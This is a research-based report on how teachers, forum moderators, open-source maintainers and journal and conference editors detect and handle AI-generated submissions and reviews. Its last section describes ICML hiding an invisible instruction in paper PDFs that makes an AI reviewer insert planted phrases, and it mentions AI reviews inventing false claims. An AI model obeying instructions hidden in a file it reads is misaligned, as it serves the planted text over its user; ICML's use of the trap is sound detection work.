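| Paxton and colleagues | 8 writing instructors in Ontario | January to June 2024 | Participants suggested other participants |
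| Robinson and Openo | 5 instructors at one Canadian college | After January 2020 | Had all reported cases, and knew the researchers |
| Seeley and Cournoyea | 37 academics at one Toronto campus | October 2023 and January 2024 | Answered an email sent to 145 people |
| Dey | 5 graduate assistants in one US department | Published in 2025 | Professional and departmental contacts |

None of the 82 people interviewed in these studies was chosen at random. People who recommend one another for interviews tend to share opinions. Lecturers who are untroubled by AI have little reason to take part, so the studies could exaggerate the distress. The studies could also miss the worst of it, because lecturers with a lot of marking may not have time for an interview.

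The interviews can't show what share of lecturers fail to report, or whether those who do report suffer more. The Emirates survey is a better guide to the share who fail to report because most of the staff replied, but it covers a single university, where the respondents had worked for an average of 3.7 years. The interviews also can't separate the effects of AI from those of heavy workloads and insecure jobs. The Canadian instructors who reported plagiarism in 2018-19 already described much of the strain that others now blame on ChatGPT.

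Staff interviewed by different researchers in the Emirates, England and Ontario all said they had difficulty acting on a suspicion of AI misuse without a source to point to, so the problem is unlikely to come from one university's badly written policy.

### Passing the proof to students

Lecturers who can't prove that a student used AI often ask the student to show that they didn't. At Rayyan, some required first drafts or set assignments in several stages, with evidence of how the work had developed. Others questioned students in person about their essays. Where lecturers don't do this, a worried student can keep notes and drafts, or rely on the version history in word processors such as Google Docs.

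The evidence on how students feel about this is thin, and much of it is second-hand. Paxton and colleagues summarize two studies. Luo (2024) interviewed students who feared false accusations, especially in large classes where the professor did not know them. Gorichanaz (2023) analyzed 49 Reddit posts and found students preparing their work "defensively" because they expected their instructors to scrutinize it. Students who post about an accusation are likely to be the ones who feel wronged, so these posts are weak evidence of how common this is.

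Keeping a record takes each student little time, but every student has to do it, including those nobody would suspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 students each spend 15 minutes organizing their drafts for an essay, for a total of 37.5 hours. If the lecturer suspects six of them and the drafts shorten each case by two hours, the lecturer saves 12 hours. The university's records would show less work for staff, but students and staff together would have done 25.5 more hours of work.

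An automatically saved version history takes the student almost no effort. It works less well for students who write on paper or paste text in from another program, and may make them look suspicious for no good reason. It also doesn't settle every case, since a student can retype a generated essay by hand. Required drafts are more useful for teaching, but the lecturer has to read them. The Rayyan lecturer who insisted on a first draft from everyone was in effect marking each essay twice, for a different reason from the instructors in Ontario.

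### Part of teaching or a threat to it

The Ontario instructors mostly hated the role. One said they had suddenly become "cops in the classroom." Filomena, who used to treat students almost as colleagues, felt forced to become stricter and more authoritarian than she wanted to be. Gareth had begun to wonder whether an improved essay reflected his teaching or the student's use of AI. This may be the most damaging effect any of them described, because a student's writing looks more suspicious as it improves.

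The instructors at Medicine Hat College saw enforcement as part of their job. They felt a duty to students who had done the work honestly and to the local employers who would hire their graduates. One York panel member called enforcement "a valuable role," and another, referring to ChatGPT, said that they were fighting "a losing battle."

Jeff Aziz, the academic integrity dean at the University of Pittsburgh, sees a first violation as a chance for a conversation, according to *What about AI and Academic Integrity?*, a newsletter article by a colleague. Aziz says that many of the students felt desperate and made a bad choice, and that very few come back for a second offense. The conversations may well work, but if universities catch only a small percentage of students who misuse AI, few would come back even if the conversations had no effect.

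The instructors' circumstances may explain much of their disagreement. Those at Medicine Hat had chosen to report, sometimes had evidence they considered beyond dispute, and could count on their deans' support. The Ontario instructors had temporary contracts, unclear guidance and often only a suspicion. They still cared about the rule, and Filomena spent unpaid hours making sure she did not pass students for their skill with AI. But they objected to having to investigate, often alone and unpaid. Five of the eight said they were grateful just to have talked about it with the interviewers, and Paxton and colleagues recommend regular discussion groups, which would cost very little.

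One of the eight, Dolores, combined the two roles. She set aside class time to sit with students while they worked and asked about their plans, sources and drafts. If they could show her work in progress, she was satisfied that they were doing it themselves, and she could help them with it during the same conversation. This is practical in a writing class where the instructor knows everyone, but much harder for someone who grades over a hundred assignments a month across several campuses.

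## Volunteer moderators and open-source maintainers

The volunteers who run online forums and open-source projects have as much trouble proving AI misuse as lecturers do, but they can act on a suspicion without a hearing. They can also stop volunteering. Researchers have studied these volunteers through interviews, activity records and comparisons of sites with and without AI bans.

### Fifteen Reddit moderators

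The most detailed interviews are in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025). In the summer of 2023, the researchers collected the rules of Reddit communities to find the ones that restricted AI content. About 4 percent of communities had a rule on AI, but among the largest 1 percent the share was 20 percent. The researchers wrote to the moderators of 60 communities, starting with the biggest, and found other moderators through social media and personal recommendations. They interviewed 15 people who together moderated over 100 communities, which ranged from fewer than ten members to more than 32 million.

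The 15 moderators disagreed about what they were trying to keep out. Some meant images, some text, and some bots (automated accounts). A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, would accept an answer that a historian had written in German and translated with ChatGPT. r/WritingPrompts, where people practice writing fiction, banned every use of AI because it defeats the purpose of practicing.

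Ten moderators worried that AI posts would harm relations between members, and nine said the posts fell below their community's standards. Eight had seen malicious uses. Five, all from the largest communities, described broad attacks, often by bots. A moderator of r/news recalled an operation in which automated comments built up the reputation scores of accounts that later tried to sway a discussion.

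Only three of the 15 moderators said AI content had increased their workload. One of them, from r/AskHistorians, complained that pasting an answer takes less effort than judging it, because a moderator has to read it all the way through. The low number is surprising because the researchers had looked for communities that were worried about AI. However, none of their six guiding questions asked about workload, so the other 12 may not have mentioned it. For some, the problem may also have eased by then. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency said AI had been a top concern early in 2023 but had calmed down since.

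### How moderators decide

Twelve of the moderators looked for telltale patterns in the post itself, such as stock phrases or repeated points. Six looked at the poster's account, where a sudden change in writing style was a warning sign. Four noticed posts that did not fit the community's usual way of writing, and four relied on their knowledge of the subject. A moderator of r/museum, for instance, would be suspicious of a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of. Lloyd and colleagues left out the most specific signs to avoid helping people evade detection.

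This takes time, and some moderators made it slower on purpose. One from r/explainlikeimfive said the team might watch an account for a while before banning anyone, and one from r/changemyview said they always tried to talk to the user. Six moderators pasted posts into detectors but did not fully trust the results. One detector flagged every poem a moderator of r/WritingPrompts gave it.

Seven moderators shared the work with ordinary members, who reported suspicious posts. This saves effort but can lead members to accuse each other, which one moderator of a political community considered a form of incivility. Some people enjoy this kind of detective work. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines how members of r/RealOrAI judge together whether images and videos are real, and when and why the group gets it wrong. Members of a cooking or history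 forum joined for other reasons and may be less careful.

The signals can also flag people who haven't used AI. Newcomers and people who learned English as a second language often have a formal style, a new account or an unfamiliar way of writing. Lloyd and colleagues cite research showing that people suspect some social groups of using AI more than others. Most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that they might be biased. Nobody tested whether their decisions were right, so we don't know how many human-written posts they removed.

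The moderators almost certainly missed some AI posts. Both r/changemyview moderators in the study were among the least worried, and one said it was not hard to tell when somebody was trolling. In 2025, members of the subreddit were outraged to learn that researchers had been posting AI-written comments there without disclosing it.

### Rules, queues and well-behaved AI posts

Lloyd and Naaman (2024), in *AI Rules?*, tracked over 300,000 public Reddit communities and found that the number with rules about AI more than doubled in a year, though they remained uncommon. Large communities and those about art or celebrities were more likely to have them. The rules often covered images, and communities usually justified them by citing concerns about quality or authenticity.

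In April 2026, r/programming temporarily banned all content related to large language models because its moderators thought repetitive posts were lowering the quality of discussion, as Boran (2026) reported in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*. Moderators can enforce a ban on a topic much more easily than a ban on a method of writing, because they can see what a post is about.

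Social support communities were less likely to have AI rules, and their existing rules may not be enough. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 reply to 17,341 posts from five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use. They listed the communities' written and unwritten norms, used a second AI model to judge whether each reply followed them, and checked its judgments against human judgments.

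About 85 percent of the replies avoided overloading the reader with information, and 60 percent offered reassurance. But 35 percent gave the kind of directive advice that the norms discourage, and 40 percent did not match what the person needed. Experts found that even some replies that followed the norms could do harm, for example by agreeing too readily with someone in distress. The communities had also developed these norms for people, who can draw on their own recovery when they give support. A moderator who checks only whether a reply follows the rules would approve many replies not written by anyone with that experience. The percentages are dated, since the researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

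Reddit moderators review a queue of posts that were reported or were caught by a community's own filters or Reddit's spam detection. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 communities about this queue. Most of them regularly had to leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation, look up the user's history or see what other moderators had done. They also had trouble coordinating with one another. The survey was not about AI, but suspected AI posts are probably among the slowest to review, because moderators judge them partly by the user's history.

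Moderators may not know why a colleague removed a post. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 594,000 of 3.7 million comments, or 16 percent, had a usable reason attached. The logs end with ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how often moderators disagree about suspected AI posts. The researchers also tested language models, which did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones, so the models would help moderators least with their hardest decisions.

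### What Reddit does about bots

Reddit's staff have more powerful tools than the volunteers. An r/AskHistorians moderator told Lloyd and colleagues about an attack by bots using ChatGPT, which ended after the moderators reported it to the company. Reddit also runs spam detection across the site. It has added a panel to the review queue that shows a user's activity in the community, and a signal that shows when other moderators are working there. In May 2025 its chief executive said unwanted AI content was the worry he heard most often from users and moderators.

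These measures work better against bots than against a person who pastes in one generated reply. A bot network leaves traces in account data that the company can see and volunteers can't, but a single pasted reply comes from an ordinary account. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that Reddit could show moderators how long someone spent editing a post, which would help them spot pasted text but raise privacy problems. They also suggest letting each community opt out of any AI features Reddit adds.

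### The Stack Exchange strike

Stack Exchange is a network of 173 question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Members earn points for good contributions, and the points unlock moderation powers. Each community also elects a few moderators to handle difficult cases. After ChatGPT came out, newcomers began posting generated answers to collect points quickly, and many communities banned such answers.

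On May 29, 2023, the company that owns the network privately told moderators to stop acting on suspected AI posts in most cases. The next day it published a milder version of the policy. The company argued that detectors flagged too many human posts and that nobody could check moderators' guesses based on writing style. It also suspected that these guesses were biased for or against people from particular countries, and that suspensions were driving away honest contributors.

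Moderators replied that they did not rely mainly on detectors. One correctly pointed out that the company had not produced any confirmed case of a wrongful suspension, but the moderators could not prove that the suspensions were right either. Bassett and colleagues describe the same impasse at universities.

The moderators organized on a private chat server and announced a strike on June 5. By the next day, 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 moderators had joined and the strikers had turned off SmokeDetector, an anti-spam tool, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023). To support the strike, users stopped asking, answering and voting. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, by Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026), describes how the strikers repurposed the platform's features to resist the policy.

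The strike lasted until August 7. Under the settlement, moderators could remove a post if it had one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. They voted 50 to 0 to go back to work. The company had been willing to publish the list of signs, but the moderators asked it not to. Secrecy makes the signs harder to evade, but a member whose answer is removed can't see or challenge the signs used to judge it. A British university that withheld its evidence in this way would risk the ombudsman upholding a student's complaint.

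*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,070 messages about the strike and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. The study found that the AI policy had set off a much older conflict. In 2019 the company had removed a popular moderator without warning, and several others had resigned in protest. In 2023 it also stopped publishing the archive of members' questions and answers, which many saw as a breach of the site's commitment to free knowledge. One former moderator thought the same AI dispute would not have caused a strike in 2015. The strike therefore shows what volunteers can do when they have lost trust in a company, but it does not show that limiting AI enforcement would be enough to provoke them.

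The strike also shows that the moderators' power came from how quickly work piled up without them. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could have coped for five days without moderators, but that on Stack Overflow the queues would fill up immediately. Leaving for good was harder than striking. Some members moved to Codidact, a similar site run by a nonprofit, but it was small, short of volunteer time and, some thought, outdated in design. One of them concluded that communities fragment rather than migrate.

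### What the bans did

The moderators were defending bans on AI answers, and researchers disagree about whether those bans helped. ChatGPT was drawing people away from Stack Exchange sites anyway, but researchers can compare communities that adopted a ban with those that did not. To use invented numbers, if weekly questions fell from 100 to 90 on a site with a ban and from 100 to 80 on a similar site without one, the estimated effect of the ban would be 10 extra questions a week, although both sites shrank.

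Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, compared communities that banned AI-generated content with a weighted mix of communities that did not. They found that bans reduced the number and quality of both questions and answers, and left fewer questions resolved. They suggest that human answers of even lower average quality partly replaced the banned AI answers, and that this discouraged people from asking questions.

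*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, by Ma, He and colleagues (2026), used data from the whole network and found that bans increased the number of questions but reduced the share that received a satisfactory answer within the expected time. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions increased on topics where AI was less reliable and people expected conversation, while answers slowed down on topics where AI could have answered reliably and conversation mattered little.

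The two studies reached contradictory results on the number of questions, but both found that bans left more of them without a good, timely answer. Both are also limited because communities chose whether to ban AI, and those with the most AI-generated answers had the most reason to do so. Some of the apparent effect of the bans could therefore have come from the AI-generated answers that prompted them. Neither study measured how many AI posts remained or how many hours moderators spent on them, so neither can show whether enforcement worked.

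The pattern Ma and colleagues found fits what the Reddit moderators said. A ban makes more sense where people come to talk to one another than where they want a quick, correct answer.

### Open-source maintainers

Open-source software relies on outsiders who suggest changes to the code. On GitHub, the main site for such projects, these suggestions are called pull requests, and a maintainer reviews each one and then merges or closes it. Generative AI lets people who know little about a project produce pull requests in bulk, and maintainers call the bad ones "AI slop."

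For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose labels or titles marked them as slop. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. Maintainers flagged hardly any before fall 2025. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and was still 335 in July. Two projects, the AI library transformers and the programming tool click, accounted for 42 percent of the total.

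The true total is certainly higher, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labeling them. But "slop" became a fashionable word during this period, so part of the increase may reflect people using a new word for a problem that already existed. Some of the flagged work may also have come from inexperienced people who did not use AI.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests. They made 90 percent of the closures themselves, and half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours. The typical pull request changed 37 lines in two files and drew one comment.

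Unlike a lecturer or forum moderator, a maintainer often doesn't need to decide who wrote something. In 42 cases the code would not build, and in 64 it did not fix the problem, which are good reasons to reject code by anyone. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 5 percent of new English-language Wikipedia articles, which were usually of lower quality and had problems such as made-up references. Wikipedia's editors can sometimes look up an article's references without settling whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

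Other decisions by maintainers were closer to guesses. In 117 cases, their only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated. In 141, they cited the project's AI policy, which might ban AI entirely, bar it for first-time contributors, or allow it if a person wrote the description. Only 14 percent of the authors had disclosed from the start that they used AI.

In 439 cases, about a quarter, maintainers gave no reason. The two busiest projects left about 45 percent of their flagged pull requests unexplained, compared with about 10 percent in the other 74 projects. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue, although the projects may also have had a policy of not replying. Lipsky would have predicted this pattern, since the workers with the most cases took the most shortcuts.

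Only 4 percent of the contributors whose pull requests were flagged protested, which Raskin and colleagues take as some reassurance that maintainers were mostly right. That reassurance is weak, because at least half of these contributors had only one flagged pull request, and someone wrongly accused on a first attempt may just leave. Raskin and colleagues also summarize an earlier study of 294 projects, which found that the share of accepted pull requests fell in 2025, and fell more for one-time contributors than for others. One-time contributors may have been sending worse code, or maintainers may have become more suspicious of them.

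Some projects have gone further than closing individual requests. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) identified ten countermeasures in the policies of popular projects. The most common were closing pull requests, blocking users and barring autonomous AI agents. Other projects restricted new contributors or stopped accepting pull requests. These measures save maintainers a lot of reading but keep out honest newcomers. Nobody yet knows whether a project can last without them.

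### Who can refuse the work

| | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Moderators of each community | Elected moderators and experienced members | Maintainers |
| Usual evidence | Writing style, account history, fit with the community | One strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones | Often faults in the code, sometimes only its appearance |
| Who can overrule them | Reddit's staff | The company, within the 2023 settlement | Usually only the project's owners |
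| How they can refuse | Quit or close the community | Strike, or move to another site | Block users or stop taking outside changes |
| Who bears the cost of refusal | Members and the company | Members and the company | Honest newcomers |

Salaried staff can also strike, and the tutors at SOAS refused to mark. But a lecturer can't expel a student from a course after one doubtful essay, or stop accepting essays from strangers. The lecturers at Rayyan University disagreed with their reporting rules but ignored them quietly and individually, and the rules stayed the same, whereas Stack Exchange's moderators acted together in public and changed their rules in two months.

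Volunteers' power still has limits. In 2023 Reddit kept its new data charges despite a mass protest by moderators, and Stack Exchange's members had no equally good site to move to. Maintainers have the most control because they can usually accept or refuse code for their projects, and turning away a stranger does them little harm in the short run. Some maintainers work for companies, however, and may be no freer to close a project than a lecturer is to close a course.

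### Whether rules mainly inform honest members

Lloyd and colleagues argue that rules against AI can be useful even when moderators can't enforce them well, because they tell well-meaning people what the community wants. Seven of the 15 moderators in their study said AI posts had become less common after their communities set rules. One from r/AskHistorians thought people used AI less once they knew it was unwelcome.

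Nobody checked these impressions. The novelty of ChatGPT may have worn off in the same months, or people may have become better at hiding their use of it. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive was more skeptical, noting that many users don't read the rules and that bots never do. r/CryptoCurrency at first allowed AI in posts if members disclosed it, but so many failed to do so that the community voted for a ban.

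Ma and colleagues offer some indirect support for the view that rules inform people. After Stack Exchange communities banned AI, members posted more informative and sociable questions and answers. Members may have changed their habits, but removing generated answers could also have raised the average.

Informing people of a rule could matter more than catching those who break it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 members of a forum would each post one AI-written comment this month. If 60 of them would not post once they learned that the forum bans such comments, and moderators catch a quarter of the other 40 comments, then announcing the rule prevents 60 comments and enforcement removes 10. But a single bot that posts 500 comments would add far more than both measures stop, and perhaps only the platform could stop it.

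On GitHub, most people whose work maintainers flagged were not mass producers. The 1,074 authors averaged 1.7 flagged pull requests each, and the most prolific had 52. Unless they were using throwaway accounts, many might have followed a clear rule shown at the right moment. People who read a project's policy and decided not to submit anything left no record, so the data don't include them.

Showing members the rule also takes none of the moderators' time. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that platforms display a community's rules in the box where members write, or ask members to tick a statement that they will follow them. People often ignore such notices, but if the notices work, moderators will have fewer AI posts to look for. The remaining posts will come mostly from people who are hiding their use of AI, so each may take longer to judge.

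## Submission records and reviewer conduct at journals and conferences

Most people who check manuscripts for journals and academic conferences are volunteers, like forum moderators. Their work leaves better records than moderation does, because every manuscript, review and decision goes through one submission system. Editors have begun to use those records to measure how much work AI has added, and conference organizers have looked for reviewers who let AI do their reviewing.

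### One journal's records

Organization Science, a leading management journal, has published unusually detailed figures on AI use in its submissions and reviews. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), written by four of the journal's editors, examines 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The editors ran each submission's abstract and each review's full text through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores a text from 0 percent (written by a person) to 100 percent (written by AI).

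Submissions were 42 percent higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The pandemic had raised them by only 20 percent. The earlier period includes most of ChatGPT's first year, so the 42 percent is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The number of papers with AI scores under 15 percent fell, so papers with higher scores account for all of the growth.

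Some of those authors would have submitted a paper without AI, so the scores alone don't show how many extra papers AI produced. Gartenberg and colleagues found better evidence by comparing business schools. They picked out 48 schools whose output in 24 prestigious journals had risen most after a ranking based on those journals appeared in 2005, and paired each with a school that had a similar earlier record but had responded less. After ChatGPT came out, submissions from the 48 ranking-conscious schools rose more than submissions from the others, by about one extra paper per school every ten months. Essentially all of the extra papers had AI scores above 15 percent.

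The editors call this a noisy measure of incentives. Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief, said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that it was hard to blame junior scholars for writing more papers when universities reward them for it.

Writing quality also fell, by the editors' measures. Scores on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length, were 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. Text with high AI scores had more jargon, but it also had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. Almost everyone who commented on the editorial before publication questioned whether such formulas measure good writing, though they do show that abstracts became harder to read.

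### What the detector score can prove

Bassett and colleagues object that nobody can check whether a flag on a student's essay is correct. The editors partly avoided this problem by including texts from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote. Pangram rated nearly all of them as human, so false positives alone can't explain the later rise.

A journal can use a detector to tell whether AI writing has increased across its abstracts, but not whether a particular author used AI. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 human abstracts, and the number of flags per 1,000 abstracts rises from 10 to 300. False positives can explain only about 10 of the 300, so AI writing has clearly increased. But an editor looking at one flagged abstract can't tell whether it is among those 10.

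A Pangram score also can't show that an author broke a rule, and the editors did not try to define how much AI use is acceptable. They used AI to outline parts of their own editorial and smooth awkward phrasing, and it scored 8.8 percent, which counts as human. Pangram can't detect AI use in coding or background research. An abstract's score represents the whole paper only on average. When the editors scored the full text of about 230 papers, some with low-scoring abstracts had high-scoring bodies, and vice versa. They oppose rejecting papers automatically because of a score.

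### Desk rejection

At Organization Science, a deputy editor reads each new paper and either rejects it or passes it to a senior editor, who can also reject it before review. The table covers submissions made after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected before review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 percent | 2,754 | 43.7 percent | 11.9 percent |
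| 15 to 30 percent | 771 | 38.9 percent | 13.1 percent |
| 30 to 70 percent | 717 | 56.8 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Over 70 percent | 473 | 69.6 percent | 3.2 percent |

The editors probably rejected these papers because they were weak, without realizing that AI had written them. AI may not have made them weak, though, since authors with weaker papers may rely on it more. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the AI score no longer predicted rejection. The data stop in February 2026, and the editors say the link between AI writing and poor quality may change if the leading models improve at writing.

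Papers scoring above 30 percent made up a quarter of these submissions and a third of the desk rejections (736 of 2,240). Without them, the editors would still have had to make the other two-thirds.

The journal coped by adding volunteers, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. This kept each person's load steady or reduced it, but some deputy editors still handle over 250 manuscripts a year, or about five a week.

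Submissions have also surged at other journals. Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, a manuscript system many journals use, reported in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that its journals received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 17 percent growth the year before. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections rose 72 percent, and the number per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Acceptances therefore grew by only about 17 percent (1.72 × 1.69 ÷ 2.49 = 1.17), so most of the extra editorial work went into turning papers away.

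Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. Journals that received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 81 percent more in early 2026, while those that received over 1,500 had a 20 percent increase. Part of the gap may be statistical, because a small journal that happened to have a bad quarter in 2025 would appear to grow when it returned to normal. Dahl says it isn't possible to tell from the data how much of the surge is low-effort AI work and how much is healthy growth in research. Either way, small journals have to handle the extra submissions, and they tend to have part-time editors and little administrative help.

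Editors at other journals may also have to deal with rejected papers. Of the 412 papers that Organization Science rejected with AI scores over 70 percent, about eight (1.9 percent) later appeared in other journals, none of them selective. The rate for papers scoring under 15 percent was 0.8 percent. These numbers are too small to prove much, and many of the rejected papers were probably still under review elsewhere.

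### Finding reviewers

On April 10, 2026, twenty editors of journals in communication, political science and related fields met to compare problems. Neyazi and Lawrence organized the meeting and summarized it in *Peer Review Challenges and the Future of Scholarly Publishing in the Age of AI*. Some journals had seen submissions double in recent years. Editors said they spent less time on ideas and more on finding reviewers and chasing deadlines. They also said more papers now fell at the edge of their journal's scope. Nearly everyone thought AI was a major cause of the rise in submissions.

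The editors thought that plenty of people were qualified to review, but that journals kept asking the same well-known scholars. Capable researchers at smaller institutions rarely got invitations, and some editorial board members did little reviewing. The report records editors' impressions and gives no figure for how many people an editor has to ask to find one reviewer.

A reader who followed up Dahl's article found that a 2025 report put the fall in researchers' availability to review at almost a third between 2018 and 2024. An example with an invented starting point shows what that does to an editor who needs two reviewers:

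If half of those invited accept: 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4 invitations

If a third accept: 2 ÷ 1/3 = 6 invitations

If submissions also rose by 42 percent and the journal sent the same share to review, it would need about 850 invitations for every 400 it sent before. Each desk rejection saves six invitations and two reviews, so editors have a strong reason to reject more papers themselves. Reviewer availability began falling years before ChatGPT, so AI added to an existing shortage.

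### Checking references

Reviewers are also supposed to notice when a paper cites work that does not exist. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies of such citations. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that almost 147,000 invented citations appeared during 2025 in four large collections of papers. Invented citations made up 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science.

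Reviewers often miss invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

Invented references are so rare that checking for them by hand is inefficient. At a rate of 0.39 percent, a reviewer would look up about 256 references for each invented one. That would take almost 13 hours at three minutes per reference, the speed assumed in the earlier example of a student's essay. Papers with invented references often have other faults, so a reviewer could save time by checking only papers that already look careless.

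The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI research conferences, first used software to check for fabricated references. The program extracted the references from each paper and looked for them in databases and on the web, according to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026). It raised many false alarms, so an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers and their reviewers, checked each flagged reference. The program chairs who ran the conference then checked again, and at least three people looked at every flagged paper. The conference rejected all papers with confirmed fabrications but allowed appeals. In total, it desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for this and other violations.

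### When the reviewer uses AI

Reviewers are also suspected of misusing AI. In November 2025, after a researcher offered a bounty for an analysis of ICLR's public files, Pangram checked the reviews of that year's submissions for AI-generated text. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that AI had written 15,899 reviews entirely and contributed to over half. ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, so much of that use may have been allowed, but submitting a wholly generated review as one's own judgment probably was not.

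Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a high number. But when Emi ran the same test on reviews for the 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, it rated none as fully generated. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) built their own detector and classed 20 percent of a sample of reviews from the previous year's ICLR as AI-generated, along with 12 percent of 2025 reviews at the journal Nature Communications. They trained it on imitation reviews from a single AI model, so it may misjudge text from others. The two results make an estimate of around a fifth believable, but they come from different years and can't show whether the share is still growing.

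If each review had a 21 percent chance of being fully AI-generated, a paper with four reviews would have a 61 percent chance of receiving at least one such review (1 − 0.79⁴). The paper's authors must answer the points in that review even if no person thought of them. Emi found that generated reviews were longer, and one author complained of getting 40 AI-written questions from a single reviewer. In *Beyond Detection*, described below, a conference chair recalled a reviewer who recommended rejecting a paper and described it as a study of children with ADHD, a condition the paper never mentioned.

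ICLR asked authors who received reviews full of false claims to report them in confidence, with evidence, so authors also help detect misuse. These reports probably uncover only some of the cases, because AI-generated reviews gave higher scores on average, and an author with a flattering review has little reason to complain.

ICLR's organizers ran two AI detectors on all 76,139 reviews, but used them only to alert the area chair when both rated a review as entirely AI-generated. The chair then weighed the alert along with other signs of a poor review, such as extreme brevity. ICLR said it would drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews, which protects quality but also leaves fewer reviewers.

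The organizers also thanked area chairs for taking on an unusually heavy workload, which was only partly because of AI. A user had exploited a flaw in the review website to publish the names of many authors and reviewers. Some reviewers then reported threats and pressure to raise their scores, and the organizers gave every paper a new area chair. Reviewers can normally reject a paper anonymously, a protection lecturers don't have.

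At Organization Science, over 30 percent of recent reviews showed some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper while allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that AI use shifted attention from data toward theory. Generated reviews had no measurable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper, and the editors suspect that they and their colleagues ignored these reviews. If so, the reviewers saved time by leaving the judging to the editors.

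### The chairs who check the reviewers

Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, studied 448 social media posts about AI in peer review and interviewed 14 people who had served as papers chairs or program chairs at AI and human-computer interaction conferences. Calls for clearer procedures and enforcement were the most common theme, in 27.5 percent of the posts, while detection and policing appeared in 12.3 percent. One of the search phrases was "problems with AI peer review," so the posts probably overrepresent complaints.

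The interviews give more detail about workload. One chair already had to check that reviews were careful and polite, and now also had to check that AI had not written them. Politeness had become a poor guide because generated reviews are polite too. Another said committee members had 8 to 15 reviews each for one conference, which tempted them to use AI. Nine of the 14 interviewees complained of vague policies, and one pointed out that a chair who suspects AI use can hardly justify acting without a clear rule. Lecturers have described the same problem.

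The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its chairs a clear rule on reviewers' use of AI and a way to prove violations. Reviewers for the 2026 conference worked under one of two policies, one that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on reviewers who would not use AI only if they were willing to review without it themselves.

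Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they and the other organizers caught reviewers who broke the ban. They hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper. People reading the paper could not see it, but an AI system that received the file could, and the instruction told it to include two particular phrases in the review. The organizers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000:

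170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 = about 14.4 billion possible pairs

A reviewer is extremely unlikely to use the right pair by accident. The organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one wrongful flag across all the reviews under the ban. Someone also read every flagged review in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was only pointing it out.

ICML's organizers found 795 violations, about 1 percent of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. ICML requires a qualified reviewer to be nominated for each paper, and 398 of the 506 were serving in that role. The organizers rejected the 497 papers for which those 398 had been nominated, about 2 percent of all submissions. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Some reviewers wrote to accept responsibility.

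The hidden phrases gave ICML known text to look for in reviews, which lecturers don't have when they check student work. But the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and it mainly catches reviewers who upload the paper and paste the AI's answer. A reviewer who used AI only to correct the grammar of a finished review would have broken the ban undetected. The 1 percent also can't be compared with Emi's 21 percent, because ICML counted only violations by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI.

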